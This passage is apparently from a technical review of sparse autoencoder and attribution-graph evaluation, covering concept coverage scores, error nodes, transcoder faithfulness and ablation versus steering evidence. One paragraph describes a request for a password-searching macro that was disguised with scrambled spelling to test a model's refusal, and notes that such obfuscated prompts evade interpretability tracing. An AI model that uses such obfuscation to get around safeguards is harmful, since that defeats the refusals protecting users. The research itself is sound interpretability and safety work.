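Here $G$ is the list of properties, $i$ is a latent and $t$ is the activation above which the latent counts as on. $F_1$ is $2PR/(P+R)$, where $P$ is the latent's specificity for the property and $R$ is its sensitivity, so a latent scores well only if both are high.

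The best dictionaries scored 0.48 for chess and 0.52 for Othello. These are averages, so 0.48 does not mean that 48% of the properties have a latent. SAEs trained on networks with random weights scored 0.11 and 0.27. Linear probes, which are simple classifiers that researchers train on activations labeled with the correct answers, scored 0.98 and 0.99.

The probes are an important control because, as Shi and colleagues point out, low coverage is hard to interpret unless somebody has checked that the model represents the property. In the board games, nearly all of the information was present in the activations, so the low scores reflect how the SAEs divided it up. The only such check in the borough test was the model's ability to answer questions.

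The best scores for rebuilding the whole board from the latents were much higher, at 0.95 for Othello and 0.85 for chess. Karvonen and colleagues predicted that a property was present if any latent with a specificity of at least 95% for that property fired. *From States to Dynamics* (2026) stresses that coverage and reconstruction are different tasks, not two ways of averaging the same result.

The scores can be far apart. Suppose ten latents each fire on a different tenth of the positions with a knight on f3, and never fire otherwise. Each has a specificity of 1 and a sensitivity of 0.1, so its $F_1$ is 0.18. Together they detect the knight every time, so the reconstruction score is 1. A dictionary can therefore contain almost all of the information about the board even though few properties have a good latent of their own. The boroughs that seemed to be missing could similarly be split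 across several latents.

In *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones*, Rocchi, Fel and Franchi (2025) use a matching rule that allows combinations of latents. For image models, they take the direction a supervised model learned for a human-labelled concept, then check whether a few latents can add up to that direction using only positive weights. The number of latents must be small because, with enough latents pointing in varied directions, researchers could build almost any direction, whether or not the SAE had learned anything about the concept.

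### Do larger dictionaries keep the same concepts?

If an SAE reliably found important features, a larger dictionary should contain most of what a smaller one does. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* took 22 safety-relevant latents that Anthropic had published from its smallest dictionary and looked for related ones among those published from the largest. Only seven had a counterpart, and some of the matches were loose, such as one that paired a latent for "seeming benign but being dangerous underneath" with a latent for people deceiving others. Latents for phishing, spying and betrayal had no counterpart.

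The author concluded that SAEs don't find a consistent set of features, and that whether an SAE finds a crucial feature may depend on the random seed. The tally is weak evidence for this, because Anthropic's lists were selected examples rather than complete lists. If all 22 latents had a counterpart in the largest dictionary and Anthropic had published about a third of those counterparts, the tally would have been the same. A commenter made this objection and gave 80% odds that a search of the full dictionary would find at least some of the missing counterparts.

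The post nevertheless identifies a quantity that neither specificity nor sensitivity measures, the chance that an SAE finds an important feature at all. Repeating the tally with access to both dictionaries would give a reasonable estimate of how often concepts recur.

### A count that ordinary activations win

Benson, Yang and Reichstein (2026), in *Decomposing Earth Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, compared SAEs with the activations they were trained on. They studied AlphaEarth, a model that turns a year of satellite images into 64 numbers for each ten-metre square of land. They used 159 classes from published maps, such as types of forest, soil and road.

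Benson and colleagues counted a class as covered if any single latent separated its pixels from others with a score of at least 0.60. The score is the probability that the latent is more active on a random pixel of the class than on a random pixel outside it, so guessing gives 0.50. A latent that was reliably less active on the class also counted. They applied the same rule to the 64 original numbers and to the principal components of those numbers.

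| Representation | Classes covered at 0.60 | Classes covered at 0.65 |
|---|---|---|
| Original 64 numbers | 151 | 147 |
| Principal components | 153 | 143 |
| Matryoshka SAE | 146 | 126 |
| BatchTopK SAE | 140 | 116 |
| ReLU SAE | 111 | 87 |
| SAE with a frozen random decoder | 129 | 110 |
| Untrained random dictionary | 120 | 88 |

Benson and colleagues call this measure unique coverage, but it doesn't require each class to have its own latent. Sixty-four numbers can cover 151 classes only if some of the numbers count for several classes. A typical one of the 64 separated 12 of 20 broad groups of classes, such as water or cropland. SAEs are supposed to undo this kind of mixture.

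The rule also works against sparse latents. If a latent fires on a share $s$ of the pixels in a class and a share $r$ of the others, its score is roughly

$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{s - r}{2}$$

A latent that fires on a tenth of all forest pixels and nowhere else has perfect specificity, but it would score 0.55 and would not be counted. The average latent in these SAEs was active on only 1.6% of pixels.

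The table shows that a high count means little without a baseline, since an untrained random dictionary covered three quarters of the list. It doesn't show that ordinary activations are more interpretable than SAEs. Each row comes from a single training run on satellite data, so the exact gaps may not hold elsewhere. The borough test didn't include a random dictionary or ordinary activations for comparison, and nobody knows how many boroughs Claude 3 Sonnet's neurons would have covered under the same rule.

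### The features that no list contains

All of these lists contain only things that people can already name. The denominator of coverage excludes features that nobody can describe, so coverage stays the same whether an SAE finds all of them or none.

Suppose a model has 1,000 features, 200 of which people could name. Researchers list 150 of those and find latents for 120, so they report 80% coverage. The SAE's coverage of all 1,000 features could still be anywhere from 12%, if it has no latents for the 850 unlisted features, to 97%, if it has latents for all of them.

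The matching rule can favour legible features a second time. In the borough test, a latent counted only if a language model described it well and a person recognized the concept in the description, so a latent that responded to a borough in some complicated way would probably have failed. The lists also omit features that are legible but dull. Karvonen and colleagues report that many of their latents reflected surface properties of the game transcript, and none of those properties are among the 768 properties of the chessboard.

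Researchers mostly acknowledge the problem. Karvonen and colleagues say that their lists depend on the researchers' preconceptions, and Rocchi and colleagues treat labelled concepts as a partial reference that reflects human choices and biases. In the satellite study, 80% of the live latents in the Matryoshka SAE matched none of the 20 groups. Some are probably too sparse to meet the threshold. Benson and colleagues point out that others may represent a concept missing from the maps, or nothing a reader would have a name for.

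How serious this is depends on what the figure is for. An auditor with a list of a hundred dangerous topics may only need to know how many of them have a sensitive latent, and for that purpose the list is the right denominator. The problem arises when someone uses the same figure to estimate how many of the model's features the SAE has found.

The frequency rule doesn't help much with that estimate. It held across four quite different categories, but all of them consist of concrete nouns, so it may not hold for features without names. Even if it does, researchers would need to know how often those features occur to work out how many an SAE finds, and nobody can search a text for a feature they can't describe.

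Another option is to use a dictionary's own latents as the list. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) do this in *Less is Enough* to find gaps in training data. They have a language model pick out the latents relevant to a task, then measure what share of those that fire on a large reference dataset also fire on a set of training examples. This is sensible for their purpose, but it can't find gaps in the dictionary because a feature without a latent is not on the list.

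Comparing two dictionaries could in principle show how many features both miss. Ecologists estimate the size of an animal population by catching $n_1$ animals, marking and releasing them, then catching $n_2$ and counting the $m$ that already have a mark. The estimate is $n_1 n_2 / m$. For two dictionaries of 10,000 latents that share 2,500, it would be 40,000 features, including illegible ones. But the method assumes that every animal is equally easy to catch. If both SAEs are more likely to learn common features, they will overlap too much and the estimate will be too low. It will be too high if they overlap too little because they split the same feature in different ways. The estimate would also leave out features that neither SAE can represent.

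## How much of a computation does a traced circuit account for?

Concept coverage describes what a dictionary contains, but not how much of a model's computation on a given prompt the latents account for. An attribution graph comes closer to showing this because it has separate nodes for whatever the latents fail to reproduce, so researchers can compare the influence of those nodes with that of the latents.

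### From transcoder to graph

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, build their graphs from a cross-layer transcoder. In an ordinary, per-layer transcoder, each latent contributes to the output of one MLP. In a cross-layer transcoder, a latent reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. If $a^k$ holds the latents' activations at layer $k$, the reconstruction of the MLP output $y^l$ at layer $l$ is

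$$\hat{y}^l = \sum_{k \le l} W^{k \to l} a^k$$

The normalized reconstruction error was 21.7% for the largest transcoder trained on Claude 3.5 Haiku and about 11.5% for the largest one trained on an 18-layer research model. When the researchers replaced all of the 18-layer model's MLP outputs with reconstructions, its top prediction matched the original model's only half of the time.

To study a particular prompt, researchers therefore add the missing part, $y^l - \hat{y}^l$, back in as a constant at every layer and token. They also hold the attention patterns at their values from the original run. The resulting local replacement model gives exactly the original output. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) points out that this is true only on that prompt, because the corrections are specific to it.

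The attribution graph maps the local replacement model. Its nodes are the prompt's tokens, the active latents, the likely outputs and the corrections, called error nodes. The edge from latent $s$ to latent $t$ has weight $a_s w_{s \to t}$, where $a_s$ is the activation of $s$ and $w_{s \to t}$ is the change in $t$'s input per unit of that activation. With attention held fixed, the weights of the edges into a latent add up to its total input. Error nodes have outgoing edges but no incoming ones, so a path traced back from the output can end at one without reaching the prompt.

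### Completeness and replacement

Both of the usual scores measure how much influence comes from error nodes. Researchers first take the absolute value of every edge weight and divide it by the total going into the same node, so that each node's inputs sum to 1. In the resulting matrix $A$, the entry $A_{ts}$ is the share of $t$'s input that comes directly from $s$. The powers of $A$ give the influence along longer paths, and adding them up gives the influence matrix:

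$$B = A + A^2 + A^3 + \cdots = (I - A)^{-1} - I$$

Averaging the rows of $B$ that belong to the outputs, weighted by the outputs' probabilities, gives each node's total influence $u$ on what the model predicts. The replacement score is the share of influence that starts at the prompt's tokens rather than at error nodes:

$$R = \frac{\sum_{\text{tokens}} u_s}{\sum_{\text{tokens}} u_s + \sum_{\text{errors}} u_s}$$

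The completeness score looks at one step at a time. If $e_t$ is the share of node $t$'s direct input that comes from error nodes, then

$$C = \frac{\sum_t u_t\,(1 - e_t)}{\sum_t u_t}$$

where the sums run over latents and outputs, and an output's weight is its probability.

Suppose an output depends on a chain of three steps, and at each step 80% of the input comes from explained nodes and 20% from an error node. The completeness is 0.80 however long the chain is. But only $0.8 \times 0.8 \times 0.8 = 0.51$ of the influence goes all the way back to the prompt, so the replacement score is 0.51. Completeness shows whether most of the individual links are present, while the replacement score, which is nearly always lower, shows whether the graph explains the output from start to finish.

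Ameisen and colleagues illustrate the scores with the prompt "Examiner interviews are available via", which the 18-layer model completes with "telephone". The graph from a cross-layer transcoder had a completeness of 0.80 and a replacement score of 0.61. With per-layer transcoders, completeness was almost the same, at 0.78, but the replacement score was only 0.37.

Most of that gap probably comes from the length of the paths. On another prompt, an analogy about capital cities, the average path from prompt to output was 2.3 steps with the cross-layer transcoder and 3.7 with the per-layer ones. Treating every step alike, as in the chain above, gives

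$$0.80^{2.3} \approx 0.60 \qquad \text{and} \qquad 0.78^{3.7} \approx 0.40$$

These values are close to the reported 0.61 and 0.37. The match is partly luck, since the lengths come from a different prompt, but it suggests that cross-layer transcoders score better mainly because their graphs have fewer steps at which influence can be lost, and to a much lesser extent because each step is better explained.

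The researchers also averaged both scores over 260 short passages of pretraining text, and cross-layer transcoders again did better. They kept only passages where the model predicted the next token correctly and with less than 80% confidence, to avoid trivial cases. The averages therefore leave out the model's mistakes, which people often use graphs to explain.

Later graphs of small models score higher. *CLT-Forge* (2026), which presents an open-source library for training cross-layer transcoders, reports a completeness of about 0.95 and a replacement score of about 0.8 on GPT-2 and Llama 3.2 1B. These figures are hard to compare with Anthropic's because the models and prompts differ.

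A higher score doesn't always mean a better imitation of the model, either. A 2025 review of replications from several laboratories, introduced by Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath, describes how one team trained its GPT-2 transcoders further to bring the replacement model's predictions closer to the original's. The divergence between the two fell from 0.33 to 0.20, but the replacement score also fell slightly, from 0.723 to 0.705.

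### What pruning costs

Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so researchers prune the graph. They rank the nodes by influence and keep the top ones until these account for a chosen share of the total influence, 80% by default. They can then recompute the scores, counting everything they removed as error. Ameisen and colleagues report the results for one prompt, in which the 18-layer model completes the acronym of the "International Advanced Security Group".

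| Share of influence kept | Nodes left | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 236 | 0.87 |
| 0.90 | 137 | 0.83 |
| 0.80 (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 0.70 | 27 | 0.58 |

Cutting the graph from 236 nodes to 55 lowers completeness by 17 points, which seems acceptable for a graph that a person can read. Halving the remaining nodes lowers it by another 12 points. The replacement score is less favorable than completeness because it compounds the losses along each path.

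Automatic grouping shows the same pattern. On Birardi's five prompts, completeness fell from 0.90 in the full graphs to 0.83 in the labelled ones, while the replacement score fell by more than twice as much. Selection can also happen before anyone computes a score. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* traces the inputs of only the 7,500 most influential latents, on the reasonable assumption that the others are unlikely to matter.

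Most readers see hand-drawn diagrams, which are smaller than the pruned graphs. Ameisen and colleagues chose not to measure how much these diagrams account for, because they deliberately leave out the "boring" circuitry. A completeness of 0.70 therefore describes the graph a diagram is drawn from, and the diagram accounts for less, by an unknown amount.

### The missing reason for attention

The scores count only what ends up in error nodes as unexplained. They don't account for how attention patterns are formed, because the method takes those patterns as given. The graph therefore shows what information moved from one token to another, but not why it moved.

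Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The graph for this prompt shows only that latents for "Sally" at the earlier name lead to latents that make the model output "Sally". The interesting step, picking out that token among all the others, happened in the attention pattern.

Multiple-choice questions have the same problem. If the question is what year the Second World War ended and 1945 is option B, the graph traces Haiku's answer back to the letter B in the list of options, but doesn't show how Haiku selected that option. Ameisen and colleagues had to search by hand to find three latents that fire on correct answers, which they showed by intervention were crucial. They report many cases where fixed attention makes a graph "essentially useless". Such a graph could still have a completeness close to 1, because it needs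 no error nodes.

The same group addressed this a few months later. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, start from the score that an attention head gives to each pair of tokens. A token attends most to the tokens with the highest scores. If $x_q$ is the activation at the token doing the attending and $x_k$ the one at the token it might attend to, the score is $x_q^{\top} W x_k$ for a fixed matrix $W$. Replacing each activation with its SAE reconstruction turns the score into a sum over pairs of latents,

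$$\sum_{i,j} z_i(x_q)\, z_j(x_k)\; d_i^{\top} W d_j$$

plus terms for the constants and the errors. The largest terms show which pairs of latents made the head attend where it did.

In the Aunt Sally example, the relevant heads attended to names in general and to the names of aunts and uncles in particular. Earlier heads had moved the information that "Sally" followed "Aunt" to the "Sally" token. When the researchers suppressed the latents for "name of an aunt or uncle" on that token in 3 to 10% of the heads, the model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted generic aunts' names instead.

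They also found a case where attention heads provided most of the explanation. Haiku says "yes" when asked whether a banana is yellow and "no" when asked whether it is red. One set of heads attends to "banana" when the colour fits, and another set does so when it doesn't. The researchers had expected the model to recall the colour of bananas and compare it with the colour in the question. The latents on "banana" that fed into the answer were fairly similar for both questions, so a graph without the heads would not have shown the difference.

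To follow individual heads, the extension replaces the transcoders with SAEs on the residual stream of every layer, so the edges through MLPs are no longer linear and may be less reliable away from the prompt studied. Tokens also compete for attention, and a high score for one doesn't explain why the others received less. On the multiple-choice question, the method confirmed that the "correct answer" latents help determine where heads attend. But when the researchers tried to trace how the model identified 1945 as correct, error nodes obscured the inputs from other tokens.

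### Latents that stay silent

The graph also leaves out latents that are inactive on the prompt, even though the model can give an answer because a latent is inactive. Haiku has "can't answer" latents, which are suppressed by latents for familiar names. The model answers a question about Michael Jordan partly because the "can't answer" latents are off, but by default they don't appear in the graph.

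Ameisen and colleagues found important inactive latents by comparing prompts about Michael Jordan with prompts about an invented Michael Batkin and looking at latents active in either. This works if the researcher can guess which prompts to compare. Otherwise there are tens of millions of inactive latents to choose from, and neither score drops when the important one is missing from the circuit.

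### When error nodes hide the answer

In one example, the scores would at least have indicated that the graph was incomplete. The researchers asked Haiku for a macro that searches for passwords, disguising the request with scrambled spelling and random capitals. The model refused, and latents related to refusal were active at the start of its reply, but almost all the graph's nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes. The researchers could see that the model had detected a harmful request, but they could not trace how.

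They note that the prompt is very unlike the transcoder's training text, so a poor reconstruction is unsurprising. But people who try to get around a model's safeguards write unusual prompts on purpose, and good average reconstruction on ordinary text offers little reassurance about those prompts. The problem also isn't limited to strange spelling. The review of replications reports that in many cases error nodes are too prevalent for researchers to trace the important circuits. That is consistent with Anthropic getting satisfying insight on only about a quarter of the prompts it tried.

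### Same output, different method

Error nodes measure how far a transcoder's output is from the MLP's output. A transcoder could match that output perfectly and still compute it in a different way. *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (Olah, 2025) gives a simple example. The original network takes the absolute value of each number in a list. Olah trained a transcoder to imitate it on data that repeatedly included the same list, three ones followed by zeros.

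The transcoder learned a latent for that whole list, but the original network has not memorized anything. Training favours this latent because it is sparser than using three separate ones. The outputs are right, but a graph would show each of the three results depending on all three inputs, although each depends on only one in the original network.

Researchers can look for differences between the real model and the local replacement model by disturbing both in the same way. Ameisen and colleagues found that the effects one layer later pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the discrepancies grew from layer to layer. The largest dictionaries seemed slightly less faithful than smaller ones, despite their better reconstructions.

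The results of a second test look better. Over 20 prompts, the influence of one latent on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of removing the first latent. But some of this agreement is nearly automatic, because with attention held fixed, an intervention is almost certain to confirm a direct edge. The experiment therefore mainly tests the steps after that edge.

*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) compares the Jacobians of transcoders with those of the MLPs they imitate. A Jacobian lists how much each output would change if each input changed slightly, so it reflects how a layer computes its output as well as what the output is. A per-layer transcoder for the open model Gemma 3 4B scored about 0.3 on a scale where 1 means the same pattern of effects as the MLP.

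They also built a replacement for the MLP from the model's own neurons, keeping only the most active ones and adjusting the result with a trained linear map. It reproduced the MLP's output much less accurately than transcoders did, yet it changed the model's predictions less. So part of what a transcoder reconstructs seems to make little difference to the predictions, and a small reconstruction error is weak evidence that the transcoder has captured the right computation.

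A perfect match of Jacobians may be the wrong target. Olah expects superposition to blur the true Jacobian with small effects that nobody needs to model. But the blurring would have to be large to explain a value as low as 0.3. In the toy example, adding a penalty for mismatched Jacobians removed the memorized list.

### Are cross-layer transcoders rewarded for skipping steps?

*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, a 2026 conference paper, argues that the shorter paths in these graphs can come from leaving out real steps. The sparsity penalty creates the incentive to leave them out. Ameisen and colleagues penalize each latent according to its activation times the length of the single vector formed by joining all its output vectors.

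Suppose layer 1 computes an intermediate result, and layer 2 uses it to compute the answer. A faithful transcoder needs a latent in each layer. If each latent has an activation of 1 and writes a vector of length 1, the sparsity penalty is roughly 2. A single latent in layer 1 could instead write both the intermediate result and the answer. Its joined vector has length $\sqrt{1^2 + 1^2} \approx 1.41$, so skipping the second step lowers the penalty. Under a limit on the number of active latents, the single latent counts as one instead of two.

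The paper demonstrates the effect on a small network whose true circuit is known. The network computes a Boolean function that is true when $a$ differs from $b$ and $c$ differs from $d$. It makes the two comparisons in its first layer and combines them in its second. A cross-layer transcoder can reproduce both layers with first-layer latents alone, using one for each of the four input combinations, out of 16, that make the function true. The graph then shows a lookup table, which is not the circuit the network uses. Because the reconstruction is perfect, the graph still has no influence from error nodes and a replacement score of 1.

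In real language models, the evidence is suggestive at best. Gemma 2 2B has memorized the MIT software licence and predicts "sell" at the right point in its list of verbs. In a graph from per-layer transcoders, general latents for lists of present-tense verbs contribute to this prediction. The graph from cross-layer transcoders has no matching latents and makes the prediction look like pure memorization. Suppressing the verb latents made the model predict "selling", which suggests that they do contribute. But nobody knows the true circuit, and the per-layer graph could be the misleading one.

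The argument may not apply to real text. A lookup table is easy with 16 possible inputs, but real text is so varied that one may be impossible, and the transcoder would then have to keep the intermediate steps. Even a shortcut that gives the right answer on every input, including new ones, can be harmful, depending on the research question. It would mislead a researcher who wants to know whether the model calculates an answer or recalls it.

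Merging layers is also often right. In the per-layer graph for an analogy about Copenhagen, one seven-step path consisted entirely of Copenhagen latents, each passing the same information to the next, so collapsing them loses little. But Ameisen and colleagues also saw Copenhagen and Denmark latents reinforcing each other in that graph, and the cross-layer version hid this.

Newer transcoders show signs of both tendencies. *Cross-Layer TopK* (Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trained one on the 36 layers of Qwen3-8B, and training could distribute 360 active latents per token freely among the layers. Most of layers 10 to 22 received 12 to 14 latents, above the average of ten, so the transcoder clearly still covered the middle of the network. Layer 3 also received 13.8, far more than its low error would justify. The researchers give the same reason as the skipping argument, that an early latent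 can write to all later layers with little extra penalty.

The middle layers were still the hardest to reproduce. With ten latents in every layer, over 40% of the variance in layers 15 to 19 remained unexplained, and the flexible budget lowered this by less than two percentage points. So an intermediate step in those layers is more likely than an early one to end up in an error node, whether or not the transcoder skips it.

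Shabalin and Piotrowski also found, in a preliminary result from two open cross-layer transcoders, that the more a latent wrote to later layers, the less it resembled any single neuron, with correlations between −0.59 and −0.93. They take this as a sign that the cross-layer connections don't follow the model's own computation. This is weaker evidence than the toy network, because a latent could also represent something real that the model spreads over many neurons. Still, as long as skipped steps can raise the replacement score, the advantage of 0.61 over 0.37 can't count entirely as better understanding.

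### From one prompt to many

A graph describes a single prompt. It can show how a model adds 57 and 39, but not how it adds numbers in general, and a high score on one sum does not guarantee a high score on the next. Lindsey, Nanda, McGrath and their co-authors call such graphs "execution traces" in the review. Finding the general method takes many graphs, and reading one by hand can take hours.

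Birardi and Paulo automate the grouping and labelling in *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting*, the 2026 successor to Birardi's study, and then test the labels. The first version relied on correlations, while the new one includes 45,596 interventions on Gemma 2 2B that swap one entity for another. The labelled groups had the predicted effect in all four factual domains. This is far more testing than anyone could do by hand, and it makes the labels more credible. However, the interventions don't recover what the graph left out, and recalling a fact from a short prompt is about the easiest kind of case.

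Long conversations need a different kind of simplification because the number of nodes grows with every token. *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (Der, Kamath and Thompson, 2026) builds graphs from activations averaged over each turn. Its SAE reconstructs these averages with a normalized error of about 0.10. The SAE's error on single-token activations is 1.80, worse than the 1.00 it would get by outputting all zeros. A completeness score for such a graph therefore measures how well the graph accounts for the averages, not the individual tokens.

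## Do the neglected components matter to what the model does?

If illegible components do very little, researchers who study only the legible ones still get a nearly complete account of how a model works. To test this, researchers have to change a component and see what happens to the output, because how strongly a component fires doesn't show how much it matters. In mice, neurons with no visible preference in a task still influenced the animal's decision when experimenters activated them.

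### Removing a component or turning it up

In an ablation, researchers fix a component's activation at a value that doesn't depend on the input, usually zero or the component's average, and let the rest of the network run. To ablate latent $i$ of an SAE, they subtract its contribution from the activation $x$ and leave everything else in place, including the SAE's error. If $F$ measures the output, for example as the log-probability of the correct answer, the effect is

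$$F(x - z_i d_i) - F(x)$$

Steering does the reverse. Researchers add a multiple of the latent's direction,

$$x' = x + \alpha\, m_i\, d_i$$

where $m_i$ is often the latent's highest observed activation and $\alpha$ sets the strength. When Templeton and colleagues held a latent for insecure code at five times its observed maximum, Claude 3 Sonnet wrote a program with a buffer overflow, a bug in which a program writes past the end of its reserved memory.

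Ablation shows whether a model depends on a component when the rest of the model is intact, while steering shows what the component can do when it is stronger than usual, possibly stronger than it ever gets on real text.

A small ablation effect is weak evidence that a component is idle, because other components may be able to do the same job. If either of two latents is enough to produce an answer, removing one has no measured effect, but removing both prevents the model from producing the answer. Some training methods encourage this redundancy, including dropout, which switches off random units during training. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018) point out in *On the importance of single directions for generalization* that a network can become robust to dropout by copying information to several places.

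A large effect is better evidence that a component matters, but the size of the effect depends on the value researchers substitute for the component's activation. In image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, Morcos and colleagues found that fixing units at their average activations hurt performance more than fixing them at zero.

### Cat neurons and confusing neurons

The same team tested whether easily interpretable units are also the important ones. For each unit in an image classifier, they calculated a selectivity index,

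$$\frac{\mu_{\max} - \mu_{\text{rest}}}{\mu_{\max} + \mu_{\text{rest}}}$$

where $\mu_{\max}$ is the unit's average activation on the class that excites it most and $\mu_{\text{rest}}$ is its average on all the other classes. A unit that is active only on cats scores 1, and a unit that is equally active on everything scores 0.

Morcos and colleagues measured how selectively each unit responded to particular image classes, then removed one unit at a time and measured how much the loss on test images rose. In a small network for handwritten digits, the rank correlation between selectivity and damage was only 0.095. In the CIFAR-10 network it was −0.428, so more selective units tended to matter less, although nearly all of this correlation came from the early layers. In a larger network trained on ImageNet, selective units were no more important than the others. Morcos and Barrett (2018) conclude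 in *Understanding deep learning through neuron deletion* that easily interpreted units such as "cat neurons" mattered no more than units whose responses are hard to interpret.

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, replied that overall accuracy hides what a selective unit does. They studied a network that sorts photographs into 365 kinds of place. Removing a unit that responds to beds lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23 points on youth hostels and by 15 points on bedrooms. Spread over all the classes, those two losses come to

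$$\frac{23 + 15}{365} \approx 0.10 \text{ points}$$

Selectivity predicted a unit's largest effect on any one class fairly well, but less selective units tended to cause more damage overall. Part of this follows from the definitions, since a unit that fires on one class has little chance to affect the others. Selectivity seems to indicate which classes a unit affects rather than the size of its total effect.

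*Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) describes a study that confirmed the results of Morcos and colleagues when it removed single units, but found selectivity mildly beneficial when it removed many at once. Redundancy could explain the difference.

All of these experiments damage a network that has already learned to rely on its units. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, instead trained networks to have more or less selectivity from the start. They used the loss

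$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{classification}} - \alpha\,\overline{SI}$$

where $\overline{SI}$ is the average selectivity index. A negative $\alpha$ penalizes selectivity and a positive one rewards it.

On Tiny ImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet, the best penalty reduced average selectivity from 0.35 to 0.22 and raised test accuracy from 51.57% to 53.60%. A stronger penalty reduced selectivity to 0.12, with accuracy about the same as in the ordinary network. Rewarding selectivity lowered accuracy, in one case to about 25%. Leavitt and Morcos also searched for the most selective combinations of units, and these were mostly less selective in the penalized networks too, except in the last two convolutional layers. The penalized networks had therefore not simply moved their selectivity from single units to combinations.

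Image classifiers can therefore work without much of their selectivity. An ordinary network may still use it, because a network trained under a penalty may solve the task differently. *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023) finds that selective units are important for learning during the first passes through the training data, though a finished network may not need them.

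Class selectivity is also a poor stand-in for legibility. A unit that detects fur is easy to describe, but it would score low on class selectivity because many kinds of animal have fur. Morcos and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure selectivity for features of this kind. Bau Lab's course page *Neuron Interpretation* describes a study that compared units with human concepts instead of classes and found that the more interpretable units mattered more for recognizing scenes. The older evidence gives no firm reason to expect legible units to matter more or less than other units.

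### Active latents and important latents

SAE latents raise a similar problem, because researchers often find them by how strongly they fire. On the prompt about the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played, most of the latents that fired most strongly were not among those with the largest ablation effects. The Lakers and California latents were both important but ranked low by activity, with California 97th.

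Templeton and colleagues also asked the model about the biggest rival of Bryant's team. The Bryant and Lakers latents again had the largest effects, but ablating the California latent changed little. The question doesn't involve a state, so this suggests that ablation was detecting what the answer required rather than anything related to Bryant.

The paper's prompts are hand-picked, and the neglected latents in them are easy to describe. In another of its examples, a character says he wants to be alone and the model predicts how he feels. The second and third most active latents respond to "be" in "want to be" and to the word "alone", while attribution ranks a latent for sadness near the top. These examples are a good reason not to choose latents by activity, but they provide little evidence about the latents that nobody can describe.

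Researchers also commonly choose latents by their correlation with a behaviour, but this can fail even with unlimited data. Suppose two latents always fire together on natural text, and the output depends only on the second. Both predict the output equally well, so only an intervention can show which one affects it.

Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, tested two ways of predicting the effect of removing a latent, using four pairs of models and SAEs. One used a linear probe fitted to ordinary prompts, and the other used the gradient of the output. Where removal had any effect, the gradient correctly predicted the direction of the effect in 91 to 97% of cases and the probe in 17 to 35%.

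The probe did worse than chance partly because it used only the last token of each prompt. It therefore predicted no change for latents that fired only on earlier tokens, and the researchers counted those predictions as wrong. Probes that averaged over tokens mostly avoided this problem but still overestimated the effects.

In one example, which Guo and colleagues chose after seeing their results, Gemma 2 9B completes "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Removing the latent with the best statistical score barely changed the probability of "Turkish", while removing the one ranked 23rd raised it from 0.349 to 0.403. When Guo and colleagues steered at five times a latent's maximum activation, the gradient's prediction was usually off by more than half of the actual effect.

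### Do legible latents steer better?

In *Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained 90 SAEs on three open models, using five designs and six levels of sparsity. They gave each SAE an auto-interpretability score and a steering score. For the steering score, they used a language model to judge whether the steered text contained the intended concept, followed the user's instruction and read fluently.

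They compared the two rankings with Kendall's tau. For every pair of SAEs, this measure checks whether the SAE with the higher interpretability score also steers better, then subtracts the share of pairs that disagree from the share that agree. The result was 0.298, with a 95% interval from 0.16 to 0.42. If no scores are tied, the more interpretable SAE steers better in about

$$\frac{1 + 0.298}{2} \approx 65\%$$

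of pairs, compared with 50% by chance. The link was strongest among the sparsest SAEs, at 0.54, and disappeared among those with several hundred active latents per token.

Wang and colleagues then selected the latents that most changed the model's confidence in its next token. Steering scores were about 50% higher than with the best earlier selection method, and tau fell to around zero. Tau may have fallen partly because of the selection itself. If every SAE contains some latents that steer well, choosing only those leaves smaller differences between SAEs to explain.

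The correlation is between whole SAEs, so it doesn't show whether the legible latents inside one SAE steer better than the illegible ones. The steering test also starts from a description of each latent. A latent with an inaccurate description would score badly even if it changed the output a lot, because the judge would be looking for the wrong concept. The test therefore can't fairly measure the effects of illegible latents, and this may explain part of the weak positive correlation.

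A latent can reliably indicate a concept in the input but have little effect on whether the model expresses that concept in its output. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) scores these two roles separately. Latents with high output scores steered the model much better, while those with high input scores were relatively ineffective, even when they looked relevant. Most descriptions of latents are based on the inputs that activate them, and *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (2025) describes the usual scoring as "entirely correlational". *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) likewise finds that picking the latents most strongly associated with a behaviour is not the best way to steer it.

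Two latents with nearly identical descriptions can affect a model's output differently. In *Downstream Connections Predict Which Features Will Steer Model Behavior*, part of Anthropic's informal updates for May, Goel, Kauvar and Turner (2026) asked a model for the colour of grass. Two active latents responded to "green" and promoted words for green. Suppressing one changed the answer to "Red", but suppressing the other had no effect.

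The difference came from the later latents that each one feeds into. The first connects to latents for colour words, and the second to latents for hex codes, the strings of digits and letters that specify colours on web pages. The second had seemed to have no effect only because the first prompt didn't call for a hex code. When the researchers asked for the hex value of green, suppressing the second latent changed the answer to the code for blue.

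Goel and colleagues collected ten groups of three to five latents that looked alike, with only one in each group steering the answer, and asked Claude Opus 4.7 to rank the candidates. A score of 0 means that the right latent always comes first, and random guessing gives 0.5. Claude scored 0.457 when given top-activating examples, and 0.355 when also given the words each latent promotes and its later connections. The researchers chose the groups because their members looked alike, so the scores don't show how often ordinary descriptions mislead.

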